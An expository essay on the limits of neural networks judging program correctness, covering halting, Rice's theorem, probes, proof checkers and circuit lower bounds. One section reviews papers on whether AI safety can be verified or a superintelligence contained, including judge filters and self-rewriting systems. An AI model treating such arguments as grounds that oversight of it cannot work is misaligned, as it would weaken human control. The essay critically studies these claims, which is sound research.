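# What a Neural Network Can Represent About Program Correctness, Given Undecidability

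## What is a correct program, and what would it mean for a network to represent correctness?

A program is correct if it does what someone requires it to do. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is correct. Large language models now write code, review it and judge whether it is correct, but a trained neural network is also an algorithm, so the same limit applies. How much a network can represent about correctness depends on what "correct" and "represent" mean. Logicians settled the meaning of "correct" decades ago, but there is less agreement about "represent".

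### Programs and specifications

A program is a finite text that tells a machine which steps to carry out. Many programs take an input, such as a number or a file, and do different things on different inputs. A program is correct only relative to a specification, which is a precise statement of which inputs the program must handle and what must be true of the result.

Some requirements apply to nearly every program in a language, such as never dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. Others are specific to one program, and its programmer has to supply them. The textbook *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) gives examples of both kinds. Programmers usually write the second kind as assertions. An assertion is a statement attached to a point in the program, and it must be true whenever execution reaches that point.

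*Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) recounts a 1949 talk in Cambridge in which Alan Turing asked how one can check a routine "in the sense of making sure that it is right". He proposed that the programmer write assertions that a checker could go through one at a time, and showed the method on a program that computed factorials by repeated addition. He also wanted the checker to confirm that the program stops, so the programmer would name a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine halts.

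A four-line program makes a convenient running example:

```
set i to 0
while i is below 100:
    add 2 to i
assert that i equals 100
```

The variable i takes the values 0, 2, 4 and so on. After fifty passes it reaches 100, the loop ends, and the assertion is true.

### Wrong results and endless runs

*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, published by Hoare in 1969, turned assertions into a formal system. Its basic statement, which textbooks now write {P} S {Q}, means that if P is true before the program S starts, then Q is true when S finishes. Hoare added the condition "provided that the program successfully terminates", so the statement expresses only partial correctness, which means that the program never finishes with a wrong result. Total correctness also requires termination, which means that the program finishes on every input the specification allows.

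Hoare's own example shows that a theorem about a program's result can be true even if the program sometimes runs forever. The program divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0, and as long as y is no greater than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proved that when the program ends, x = r + y·q and r is smaller than y. The proof requires only that the inputs be nonnegative integers, so y may be 0. In that case each pass subtracts 0 and the loop never ends. The theorem is still true because it applies only to runs that end, and Hoare called it a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness.

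Small changes to the running example produce the same split.

| Loop | What happens | Partially correct? | Terminates? | Totally correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| while i is below 100, add 2 | stops with i = 100 | yes | yes | yes |
| while i is below 100, add 3 | stops with i = 102 | no | yes | no |
| while i is not 100, add 3 | goes from 99 to 102 and never stops | yes | no | no |

The last program counts as partially correct for a rather empty reason: no run ever reaches the assertion, so no run violates it.

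The table assumes that i can grow without limit. Real machines store numbers in a fixed number of bits, and Hoare listed three things a language might do when a number gets too large: stop the program, stay at the largest value, or wrap around to the beginning. Whether a program is correct therefore depends on the rules of the programming language as well as on the specification. For example, with 32-bit numbers that wrap around, the last loop in the table reaches exactly 100 after 2,863,311,564 passes, and the program becomes totally correct.

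### Text and behaviour

A syntactic property of a program concerns its text. For example, a simple search can determine whether a program contains a while loop. A semantic property, such as that an assertion never fails, depends only on what the program computes.

The size of a change to a program's text does not determine its effect on the outcome. Replacing the whole loop in the running example with "set i to 100" removes most of the text but leaves the outcome the same, while changing the 2 to a 3 alters one character and makes the assertion false. Edsger Dijkstra stressed in *On the reliability of programs* that any statement about a program's correctness is a statement about the computations the program may evoke, although the programmer only handles the text. Similarly, a language model that reads code receives text, but has to answer a question about behaviour to judge correctness.

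Executing the running example once proves it correct, because it has no input and so has only one possible execution. More generally, the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that trying every input amounts to a proof whenever there are finitely many inputs.

Most programs have too many possible runs to check them all. Suppose the running example reads a whole number n and uses it in place of 100, so that the loop runs while i is below n and the assertion checks that i equals n. Runs with n = 2, 10 and 100 all succeed. With n = 7 the loop stops at 8 and the assertion fails, as it does for every odd number and every negative one. A tester who tried only round numbers like 10 and 100 would miss these failures. The same program is correct under a specification that allows only even numbers from 0 up.

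Even a finite set of inputs can be too large to test. Dijkstra gave the example of a machine at his university that multiplied 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 pairs of such numbers, so at 2^14 multiplications a second, testing them all would take about 30,000 years. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none, and that showing this requires reasoning about the mechanism's internal structure.

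Failing inputs can also be extremely rare. Møller and Schwartzbach give the example of a program with no loops that reads three integers and reports whether their cubes add up to 42. Mathematicians had wondered since 1954 whether such integers exist, and they found some in 2019 after more than a million hours of computing. For those 65 years, a false assertion that the sum is never 42 would have passed every test anyone ran.

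Termination can be just as hard to prove. Consider a loop that starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture, from 1937, is that this loop ends for every starting number. By 2020 computers had confirmed it for all numbers up to 2^68. In September 2026 ProofAtlas, a site for computer-checked mathematics, carried a proof that some fixed positive fraction of all starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps. The full conjecture is still open, so nobody knows whether this short loop is totally correct.

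### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a procedure that takes a program and a specification and either passes the program or declines to. It is unsound if it passes a program that violates the specification, and incomplete if it declines to pass one that satisfies it.

| | Verifier passes the program | Verifier does not pass it |
|---|---|---|
| **Program is correct** | right | false alarm: a warning about an error that no execution can reach |
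| **Program is incorrect** | missed bug: a real error that the verifier declares absent | right |

A sound verifier never passes an incorrect program, so the lower left cell stays empty. A complete verifier passes every correct program, so the upper right cell stays empty. Each property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that passes everything is complete. Undecidability rules out a verifier that has both properties and is guaranteed to give an answer for every program.

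Many tools can therefore also answer "maybe", which counts as not passing the program. An analyser that always answers "maybe" is never wrong but is useless. Møller and Schwartzbach describe the engineering task as giving the definite answer as often as possible in a reasonable time.

Some papers use the word "sound" the other way round. Smaragdakis (2016) notes that "sound" typically means catching all bugs when it describes a static analysis, which examines the program's text without running it, but warning only of true bugs when it describes a dynamic analysis, which observes actual runs. Calling a bug-finding tool sound may therefore mean only that it raises no false alarms, and it may miss any number of errors. Below, "sound" always means that no incorrect program is accepted.

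Papers also often use "sound" more loosely, for tools that are deliberately unsound in some respects. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, reports that every realistic tool for analysing whole programs that its writers knew of made such choices. A tool might, for example, assume that JavaScript's "eval" command, which runs a piece of text as code, does nothing. The manifesto proposed calling these tools "soundy" instead.

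### What a network does with a program

A neural network is a large arithmetic function arranged in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Numbers called weights determine what each layer computes. Training adjusts the weights, and afterwards they normally stay the same for every program the network receives.

Most large language models are transformers, a type of network that works on sequences. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are short pieces such as "while" or "100", and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer then recomputes every token's vector, using the vectors of other tokens as well as its own. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

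If a model answers immediately when asked whether the running example is correct, it must do all its computation in one pass through its layers. It can instead write out the values of i first. Text that a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought, and each token of it gives the model another pass through the layers.

### Three senses of "represent"

A network might represent a program's correctness in its verdict, in its hidden states, or in evidence that something else can check. What a network can represent differs among the three.

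A network represents correctness in the first sense, as a verdict, if it outputs "correct" for correct programs and "incorrect" for all others. Testing it on one program can't establish this, because a network that always outputs "correct" is right about the running example but wrong about the version that adds 3. A claim that a network represents correctness in this sense must therefore specify a class of programs, such as all programs, all programs below a certain length, or the programs people actually write, and how many errors are tolerable. The computability results apply most directly to this sense, because a network that gives verdicts is an algorithm for deciding correctness.

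A network's hidden states might carry information about whether a program is correct, whatever the network outputs. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the hidden states. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes how to test whether the first hidden layer of a model that translates between English and French carries information about the input's language. One feeds the layer's values to a probe, compares its predictions with the truth, and adjusts the probe until the error levels off. If the error levels off low enough, the layer carries the information. For code, the training examples would be programs already known to be correct or incorrect.

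A successful probe is harder to interpret than it looks. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels at which researchers speak of representation. At the lowest level, an internal state carries information about something. At the next, the information is useful or is in a format that later processing could readily use. At the highest, the system uses the information.

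For correctness, the lowest level is close to trivial. Given a specification and the rules of the language, the text of a program determines whether it is correct, so any hidden state that preserves the text also contains that information. Baker and colleagues use a comparison from vision that applies here. The signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to process it much further before a simple readout could extract that identity. Probes are kept simple because a decoder powerful enough to extract correctness from a bare copy of the program would have to do the verification itself, and its success would not be evidence about the network.

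A network also need not rely on a property that a probe can read from its hidden states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a hidden state can hold information that later computation never uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing. Finding out whether the network uses the information requires an intervention. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. Probes could recover from the network's activity which pieces stood on which squares. A researcher can alter the pattern for one square and see whether the network's next move changes to match. Without such a test, a probe for correctness doesn't show whether the model's own verdict depends on what the probe found.

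The remaining possibility is that the network produces evidence. For an incorrect program, this can be very short. To show that the version with input n is wrong, the network only has to give n = 7, and anyone can run the program on that input and see the assertion fail. For a correct program, the evidence is a proof, typically built around a statement that stays true through every pass of the loop, and a proof checker can check each step mechanically.

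When a checker verifies every proof, a network can be useful even if most of its attempts fail. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports a large trial in which language models wrote proofs in Lean, a language whose checker verifies each step. The trial used open mathematical problems rather than programs, but the same method applies to programs, with the model proposing proofs and the checker verifying them. The most capable system resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures drawn from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. A network that judged programs without a checker would be useless if it succeeded on fewer than 3 cases in 100, but the nine results can still be trusted because confidence in them depends on the checker and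 the statement it checked, not on the model's success rate.

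## What do the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out?

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm halts with the right answer on every instance, so halting is undecidable. In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to nearly every question about what a program computes, including whether the program is correct. Both proofs apply unchanged to trained networks.

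### A network that predicts halting

No neural network can decide halting, which means correctly outputting "halts" or "runs forever" when given the text of any program and any input. Anyone who had such a network could use it to build a program that it misclassifies.

The program is easy to build because a trained network is only arithmetic on a fixed list of weights. A programmer can copy the weights into an ordinary program, together with the code that runs them, and add two lines:

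```
contrary(p):
    run the network on program p with input p
    if the network outputs "halts", loop forever
    if the network outputs "runs forever", stop
```

The input p is the text of a program. Contrary is itself a program, so a user can run it on its own text. The network then has to predict whether contrary halts on its own text, which is the run under way. Contrary loops forever if the network outputs "halts" and stops if the network outputs "runs forever", so the network is wrong in both cases. This contradicts the assumption that the network is never wrong.

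The argument does not depend on the network's size or training. Developers could retrain the network until it gave the right answer about contrary, but a programmer could then write a new version of contrary that contains the new weights, and the retrained network would get that version wrong.

Real language models also cannot decide halting for every program because they cannot read every program. The text of contrary, for example, contains all of the model's weights, which is far more text than any current model can read at once. The proof leaves open whether a network could correctly decide halting for all programs below a certain length.

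Language models usually pick their tokens at random, so the same question can get different answers. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that randomness does not make halting decidable. Suppose a randomised classifier gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3 on every program. An ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of coin flips, add up the probability of each answer, and output the first answer whose total passes one half. That program would decide halting, which is impossible, so the randomised classifier cannot exist.

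### From halting to correctness

Rice's theorem covers every semantic property that some programs have and others lack. The proof turns any method for deciding such a property into a method for deciding halting.

Take the specification "for every whole number n, return 2n", and suppose a network decides whether programs meet it. To find out whether some program A halts on an input x, write a new program T that does the following with its own input n:

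1. Run A on x and throw away the result.
2. Return 2n.

If A halts on x, T reaches the second step and returns 2n for every n, so it meets the specification. If A runs forever on x, T never returns anything, so it doesn't meet the specification. The network's verdict on T therefore reveals whether A halts on x. We can write T by pasting A and x into a template, and we never have to run it. Since no algorithm decides halting, no algorithm decides whether programs double their inputs.

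The same proof works for other properties if we replace the second step with any program that has the property, as long as a program that runs forever on every input lacks it. For partial correctness, the second step should instead return a wrong answer, because a program that runs forever counts as partially correct. T is then partially correct exactly when A runs forever on x, so a network that decided partial correctness would again decide halting.

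Rice stated his theorem for the function a program computes, meaning which inputs it halts on and what it returns. Questions about what a program does while it runs, such as whether it ever deletes a file, are undecidable for the same reason, since the second step of T can be to delete a file.

### Some correctness properties are harder than others

Some, but not all, undecidable properties are semi-decidable. A property is semi-decidable if some algorithm halts and answers "yes" on exactly the programs that have it, though it may run forever on the others. Halting on a given input is semi-decidable because an algorithm can run the program on that input and answer "yes" if it halts.

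"Crashes on some input" is also semi-decidable. A search can run the program on input 0 for one step, then on inputs 0 and 1 for two steps each, then on inputs 0, 1 and 2 for three steps each, and so on. If any input causes a crash, the search eventually finds it. Running the program to completion on each input before trying the next could miss the crash, because the program might run forever on an earlier input.

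"Never crashes" is not semi-decidable. If it were, one could alternate between searching for a crash and running the procedure that confirms there is none. One of the two would always finish, which would decide whether the program crashes, and Rice's argument rules that out. The same is true of partial correctness. A violation consists of an allowed input and a number of steps after which the program stops with a wrong result. Anyone can check a violation by running the program, provided that an algorithm can compare the input and output with the specification, but no equally general method confirms that there are no violations.

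Requiring proofs does not remove this limit. Pérez-Acle considers any scheme in which a checker that always halts examines a finite piece of evidence, such as a formal proof. The programs that such a scheme can certify form a semi-decidable set, because one can try every possible piece of evidence in turn. The set of programs that never crash is not semi-decidable, so a sound scheme must leave some of them uncertified.

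Pérez-Acle also shows how to write a safe program that a given sound checker fails to certify. The program searches all possible evidence for a piece that the checker accepts as showing that the program itself is safe. If it finds one, it performs the forbidden action. A sound checker accepts no such evidence, so the search never ends and the program never performs the action. For four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the uncertified program consisted of the checker plus only 938 to 949 characters.

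"Halts on every input" is harder still, because neither it nor its opposite is semi-decidable. Observing that a program halts on a million inputs leaves the rest open, and observing that it has not halted yet on some input does not show that it never will. Pérez-Acle proves this with two programs, each of which contains a program A and an input x:

- On input n, run A on x for n steps. Loop forever if A has halted by then, and otherwise return 0. This program halts on every input exactly when A never halts on x.
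- On any input, run A on x and then return 0. This program fails to halt on some input exactly when A never halts on x.

A procedure that could confirm that a program halts on every input could therefore confirm that A never halts, and so could a procedure that confirms the opposite. No procedure can do that for every A, because running A alongside it would decide whether A halts.

Total correctness is as hard to decide as halting on every input. It requires the program to eventually stop with the right result on every allowed input. Running the program can confirm this if the specification allows finitely many inputs, but not if it allows infinitely many.

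| Property | Can finite evidence always confirm it? | Can finite evidence always refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Halts on one given input | yes: a run that stops | no |
| Crashes on some input | yes: a run that crashes | no |
| Never crashes | no | yes: a run that crashes |
| Partially correct | no | yes: a run with a wrong result |
| Halts on every input | no | no |
| Totally correct | no | no |

Logicians distinguish the two properties by the form of the statement. "Never crashes" means that for every input and every number of steps, no crash has occurred. "Halts on every input" means that for every input there exists a number of steps after which the program has stopped, and the extra "there exists" places it one level higher. An imaginary device that correctly decided every halting question could also decide whether a program ever crashes, by determining whether a search for a crash halts.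 Pérez-Acle proves that such a device still could not decide whether a program halts on every input.

### What the theorems leave open

Rice's theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs, as one reply to the forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* pointed out. Proofs about specific programs remain possible, and a program that consists only of "return 0" obviously halts. The post discussed thought experiments in which one AI agent reads another's source code to predict its behavior. Its writer read too much into the theorem, as is easy to do, and asked how an agent could learn anything from the code if no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program has some property.

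Another reply cited languages such as Coq, now called Rocq, in which every program that passes the type checker halts. But such a language cannot express its own interpreter, a program that runs any program in the language. If it could, someone could write a program that takes a text p, runs p on p, and returns the result plus one. When run on its own text, that program would have to return a number one larger than the number it returns.

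Other questions about programs can be undecidable even when the programs are guaranteed to halt. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that, for a fixed program A and input x, takes a number n and returns 1 if A halts on x within n steps and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, but it returns 0 on every input exactly when A never halts on x.

Syntactic properties are decidable, and some guarantee semantic ones. For example, a program whose text contains no division cannot divide by zero. Checking for the absence of division is sound but incomplete, since it also rejects programs that divide safely.

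Questions with a time limit are decidable too. To find out whether a program crashes within a million steps, one can run it for a million steps. No checker can be right about every program and always answer well before the time limit, because a variant of contrary could run the checker on its own text and still have time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

Pérez-Acle built such an opponent for each of eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated its opponent for the full time limit was right at every limit. The other seven, including one that simulated half the steps and one that searched the program's text for the forbidden action, were wrong every time. A network that answers after one pass through its layers is also a fast checker, so there must be programs with long time limits on which it errs or declines to answer.

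### Every tester has infinitely many hard instances

A three-way tester answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and is right whenever it answers yes or no. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, describes one that simulates the program for up to 9^(9^n) steps, where n is the combined length of the program and its input. It answers "yes" if the program stops and "no" if the program returns to exactly the same state as at an earlier step, because the program will then repeat forever. Otherwise it answers "I don't know".

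An instance is a program together with an input, and it is hard for a tester if the tester answers "I don't know". Every tester has at least one hard instance, since a tester without any would decide halting. Valmari shows that every tester in fact has infinitely many:

1. Let T₁ be a tester and I₁ an instance that is hard for it. The program in I₁ either halts or does not, so either "yes" or "no" is the right answer.
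2. Let T₂ be a tester that gives this right answer on I₁ and otherwise answers as T₁ does. T₂ is also never wrong, and it has one hard instance fewer.
3. T₂ must still have a hard instance, I₂. It differs from I₁, and it was already hard for T₁.
4. Repeating the step gives T₃ and I₃, T₄ and I₄, and so on without end.

These instances are all hard for T₁, so T₁ has infinitely many hard instances. But no instance is hard for every tester, because the second step can remove any chosen instance. A developer who collects a model's failures and trains the model to correct them is doing something similar, and may fix every failure found so far without ever fixing them all.

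The second step shows that T₂ exists, but not how to find it. There are two candidates, one that answers "yes" on I₁ and one that answers "no", and possibly nobody knows which is right. The argument also doesn't show how common hard instances are.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) uses the same kind of construction to show that people can prove a fact that an AI system cannot output. The system may answer "don't know" but never makes a false claim. In the simplest version, a program runs the system on the program's own text, loops forever if the system declares that the program always halts, and otherwise returns 0. That declaration would be false, so the system never makes it and the program returns 0. People who assume that the system never makes false claims can follow this proof and conclude that the program halts, which the system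 cannot declare.

Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that an accurate, trusted system cannot match human reasoning, if matching it means solving every instance for which people have a proof. But the people's proof relies on their trust in the system. A second AI system that starts from the same trust can also output the right answer, as expected if no instance is hard for every tester. The result therefore does not show that human reasoners have a general advantage over machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that they do.

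### Real computers have finite memory

Turing's proof assumes that programs can use as much memory as they need, but no real computer has unlimited memory. With finite memory, halting is decidable. Suppose a program has b bits of memory in total, including the record of which instruction comes next. It can be in at most 2^b different states, so if it has not stopped after 2^b steps, it must have been in some state twice. A deterministic program always does the same thing from the same state, so it will loop forever. Running the program for 2^b steps therefore shows whether it halts.

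This works for very small programs. The earlier loop adds 3 to i until i equals 100. If i is a 32-bit number that wraps around, the program's state is those 32 bits plus a few more to record which step it is on, and an ordinary computer can run it to the end in seconds.

One kilobyte of memory is 8,192 bits, which allows 2^8192 states, or about 10^2466. A computer that took a billion billion steps a second would have completed fewer than 10^36 steps since the Big Bang. Even 10^80 such computers, roughly one for each atom in the observable universe, would together have completed fewer than 10^116 steps.

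A cleverer method cannot avoid this much computation on every program. Pérez-Acle adapts the contrary program to show that a checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory must use more than m − c bits, where c is a constant that depends on the checker. On some of these programs, it must also take a number of steps proportional to 2^m. If the checker were smaller or faster, one of the programs could run it and do the opposite of its answer.

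The objection is therefore correct, but it doesn't provide a usable method. Like undecidability, the infeasibility concerns the worst case. A program that prints one word and stops is easy to verify even on a machine with a terabyte of memory, because a proof can skip nearly all the machine's states.

### Can anyone verify that an AI system is safe?

Safety is a semantic property, so several papers have used these theorems to argue that no one can verify that an AI system is safe. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that runs any given program on a given input and then harms people. It does harm exactly when the given program halts, so no algorithm can decide for all programs and inputs whether running them will harm people.

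This part of the argument applies the halting problem in the usual way. To extend the result from all programs to a single AI system, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and that its input, the state of the world, can include any program. They conclude that no algorithm can contain such a machine, which would mean stopping it when it would do harm and letting it run otherwise.

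The assumption supports less than it seems to. A machine can simulate arbitrary programs without harming anyone if it runs them in isolation and doesn't let them trigger any outside action. If the machine does carry out the actions specified by the programs in its input, it is easy to show that it isn't safe on every input, because some input contains a harmful program. It is still undecidable which inputs lead to harm.

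The definition of containment is also strict, because the controller must never stop a harmless run. A controller that stops every doubtful run, or that blocks a harmful action when the machine attempts it, does not have to solve the halting problem. It still has to recognise harmful actions, which are not labelled as harmful outside of mathematical proofs.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, argues that engineers can verify a particular system even though no procedure can verify arbitrary programs. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers can also design a system so that it doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had dismissed restricted programs as too limited for a superintelligence,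 which would have to deal with problems like epidemics and climate change. CSER replies that those problems are not arbitrary either. It concedes that a complex AI system may still be very hard to predict in practice, but that difficulty does not come from Rice's theorem.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of behaviour. They propose making models safe by design, starting from components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. This works well for halting, because each layer of a neural network takes a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers halts. A language model that generates text until it produces an end marker might run forever, as might an agent that calls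 the model in a loop, so Melo and colleagues add a counter that stops the process after a fixed number of steps.

For other properties, Melo and colleagues use a filter. A "judge" function checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a fallback output that the judge is known to accept. If the model and the judge always halt, every output of the combined system passes the judge. The theorem is sound, but the difficulty now lies entirely in defining the judge, which they acknowledge is the main practical problem. A long sequence of actions may also be harmful even if the judge accepts each one.

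In the 2024 paper, Melo and colleagues argue that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable. This is true for inputs with a fixed length of L bits, because one can in principle test all 2^L of them, but not for inputs of unlimited length, as Pérez-Acle's always-halting program above shows. The title of a later version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), therefore overstates the result.

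Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, raises a different objection to Melo and colleagues. He grants that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though in the worst case infeasible to check. But an AI system that rewrites itself could turn into any of infinitely many finite systems, and Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can confirm every statement that holds in all finite structures. The objection rules out a verifier that must judge every possible successor. A developer could instead keep a fixed checker outside the system and refuse any new version that comes without a proof of safety. This would block some safe versions, but no unsafe version would get through unless the checker or its definition of safety were wrong.

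In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no verifier of AI systems can be sound, complete and fast at once, where "fast" means that its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system. Agarwal presents two barriers and holds that each would remain without the other.

Agarwal's "semantic barrier" rests on Rice's theorem for systems that can carry out any computation. For ordinary feedforward networks, it rests on a result that checking their properties is NP-hard, so no fast method handles every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. She notes that deployed language models fall under the hardness result, not Rice's theorem, because their context and precision are limited.

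The "statistical barrier" is supposed to hold even if P = NP. Agarwal argues that a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, so there will always be a safe system and an unsafe one that behave identically on all of them. The verifier must give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them.

This argument assumes that the verifier has access only to the system's outputs. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, and two systems with the same outputs on the tested inputs can have different parameters. In the paper's main example, each system has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1, outputs 1 on every input x above θ and 0 on the rest, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier that can read θ can compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and fast. A verifier that can only run the system does nearly as well by testing it at x = 0.05.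 The output is 1 if θ is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so the only aligned system that fails the test is the one with θ exactly 0.05.

Agarwal's experiment also supports this. She trained a small network whose output was supposed to be at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region, and applied a method that uses the weights to compute bounds on the output for a whole region at once. It certified boxes that covered up to 49% of the square. Each box contains infinitely many inputs, so no finite number of tests could have covered it. Agarwal attributes the failure to certify the full square to the statistical barrier, but the bounds may have been too loose, or the network's output may have fallen below 0.5 somewhere in the square.

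Only the semantic barrier applies to a verifier that can read the parameters. If P and NP differ, this barrier alone means that no verifier is sound, complete and fast for all networks. The statistical barrier applies to outside auditors who can send inputs to a system but cannot inspect its weights, and who do not know in advance which inputs would separate a safe system from an unsafe one. Like Dijkstra's tester, they can find errors but cannot show that none are left.

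## Could a large network be right about all short programs, or nearly all programs?

Turing's proof doesn't rule out a network that is right about every program up to a given length. Such a network exists for any length, but it soon becomes too large to build as the length grows, and no general method can find it for every length. The proof also doesn't rule out a network that is right about all but a tiny share of programs, but whether one exists depends on the programming language and on how one counts programs.

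To keep the counting simple, assume for now that every string of bits is a program, that programs take no input, and that the question is whether they halt.

### A table of right answers

There are 2,097,151 programs of at most 20 bits, including the empty one. Each either halts or runs forever, so a table with one bit per program can hold all the right answers in about 262 kilobytes. A network can store this table with one hidden unit for each program that halts, weighted to activate only when the input matches that program. This takes at most about 44 million weights, far fewer than today's large language models have.

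For any finite set of programs, a table of the correct answers exists even if nobody knows what is in it, so some algorithm decides halting for the whole set by looking up the answers. Valmari uses this fact to show that any halting tester has an improved version that is right about all instances up to a chosen size. The same reasoning applies to every other yes-or-no property, including total correctness under a fixed specification.

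For halting, 21 bits can replace the whole table:

1. Write down how many of the 2,097,151 programs halt. This number fits in 21 bits.
2. Run all the programs in parallel and count the ones that stop.
3. When the count reaches the number from step 1, declare that all the remaining programs run forever.

| Longest program | Answers in the table | Bits needed for the count |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 2,097,151 | 21 |
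| 40 bits | about 2.2 × 10^12 | 41 |
| 576 bits | about 5 × 10^173 | 577 |

The last row is for programs as long as the four-line running example, which has 72 characters of eight bits each.

Even part of the count is useful. Someone who knows only the first 10 of the 21 bits can replace the rest with zeros. The resulting number is at most 2,047 too low, so someone who stops there misjudges at most 2,047 programs, or about one in a thousand. Each further bit roughly halves the maximum number of errors.

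The count cannot be compressed much further. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited*, prove this for "optimal" languages, in which the shortest program for any output is at most a constant number of bits longer than in any other language. Anyone who has the count for programs of up to n bits can find all those that halt, collect their outputs, and print a string that is not among them. If a program much shorter than n bits could produce the count, this procedure would fit into n bits and print a string that no program of up to n bits prints, which is a contradiction.

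A tester that is right about all programs of up to n bits must therefore contain about n bits of information. A network could easily meet this requirement if it had unlimited time.

### The busy beaver function and Omega

The 21-bit method has to wait for the slowest program that halts. The busy beaver function BB(n) is the longest running time of any halting program of at most n bits. It eventually exceeds every computable function f, because a program can contain the number n, compute f(n), and then run for that many steps. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, so for large n the program is shorter than n bits, and BB(n) is at least f(n).

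Stopping early does not help much. Bienvenu and colleagues show that after BB(n/2) steps, 2^(n/2) of the halting programs are still running, up to a constant factor. Reducing the unfinished share of programs to 2^(−k) takes roughly BB(k) steps, although their bounds also include smaller terms that depend on n.

Gregory Chaitin defined a number, Omega, that contains the same information as the counts. Omega is the probability that a program halts if coin flips choose its bits one at a time. The definition requires a language in which no program is the beginning of another, so that the machine can tell where each program ends. Each halting program of k bits then contributes 2^(−k) to Omega.

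Someone who knew the first n bits of Omega could run all programs in parallel and add up the contributions of those that halt, until the sum reached the number those bits give. If a program of at most n bits halted after that, it would add at least 2^(−n) and push the sum above Omega. So any program of at most n bits that is still running at that point will run forever.

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) compares Omega with a plain list of halting answers. The first N answers contain only about log N bits of information, but the first N bits of Omega contain about N, so Omega is practically incompressible.

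This also shows that some correctness tables have no short description. One example is a table of which programs halt on every input, as total correctness requires. For any number i, we can write a program that takes a number s, computes better and better estimates of Omega starting with the s-th, and stops when the i-th bit of an estimate is 1. The estimates eventually settle, so this program halts on every input exactly when the i-th bit of Omega is 1. The program is about log₂ i + c bits long, where c is a constant. A table for programs of up to n bits therefore contains roughly the first 2^(n−c) bits of Omega, and no method can compress these bits much, however long it runs.

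### Why a fast network needs the large table

A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed series of layers once, so it cannot run a program for BB(n) steps. To see how large the network has to be, we can treat it as a circuit of gates that each combine two bits into one.

There are 2^(2^n) yes-or-no functions of n bits, but describing a circuit with s gates takes only about s log s bits, so there are too few small circuits to compute them all. *Symmetric Exponential Time Requires Near-Maximum Circuit Size* (2023) gives the standard result that almost all functions of n bits need about 2^n/n gates, and that no function needs many more. For n = 20, this is about 52,000 gates.

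Halting might have been one of the exceptions, but in a language that can embed data densely it isn't:

1. An algorithm can go through all functions of n bits and find the first one that no circuit with fewer than 2^n/n gates computes. Call it f. The search is extremely slow, but it always ends.
2. Write a program that contains an n-bit string x, finds f in this way, and halts if f(x) is 1 but loops forever if it is 0. The program has n + c bits, where c is the length of everything except x.
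3. A circuit that is right about halting for all programs of n + c bits also computes f, if we fix the c bits and vary x. It therefore needs at least 2^n/n gates.

If c is 1,000, for example, a network that is right about all programs of 1,100 bits, or about 140 characters, needs at least 10^28 gates. For a model with a trillion weights, one pass over a program that long amounts to very roughly 10^18 gates, assuming several thousand gates per multiplication.

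The function f is computable, so undecidability isn't the obstacle. The function doesn't have to be artificial, either. *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity* describes a result by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht about statements of arithmetic in which every variable has an explicit upper limit. An algorithm can decide all such statements, but circuits that decide them must grow exponentially with the length of the statement.

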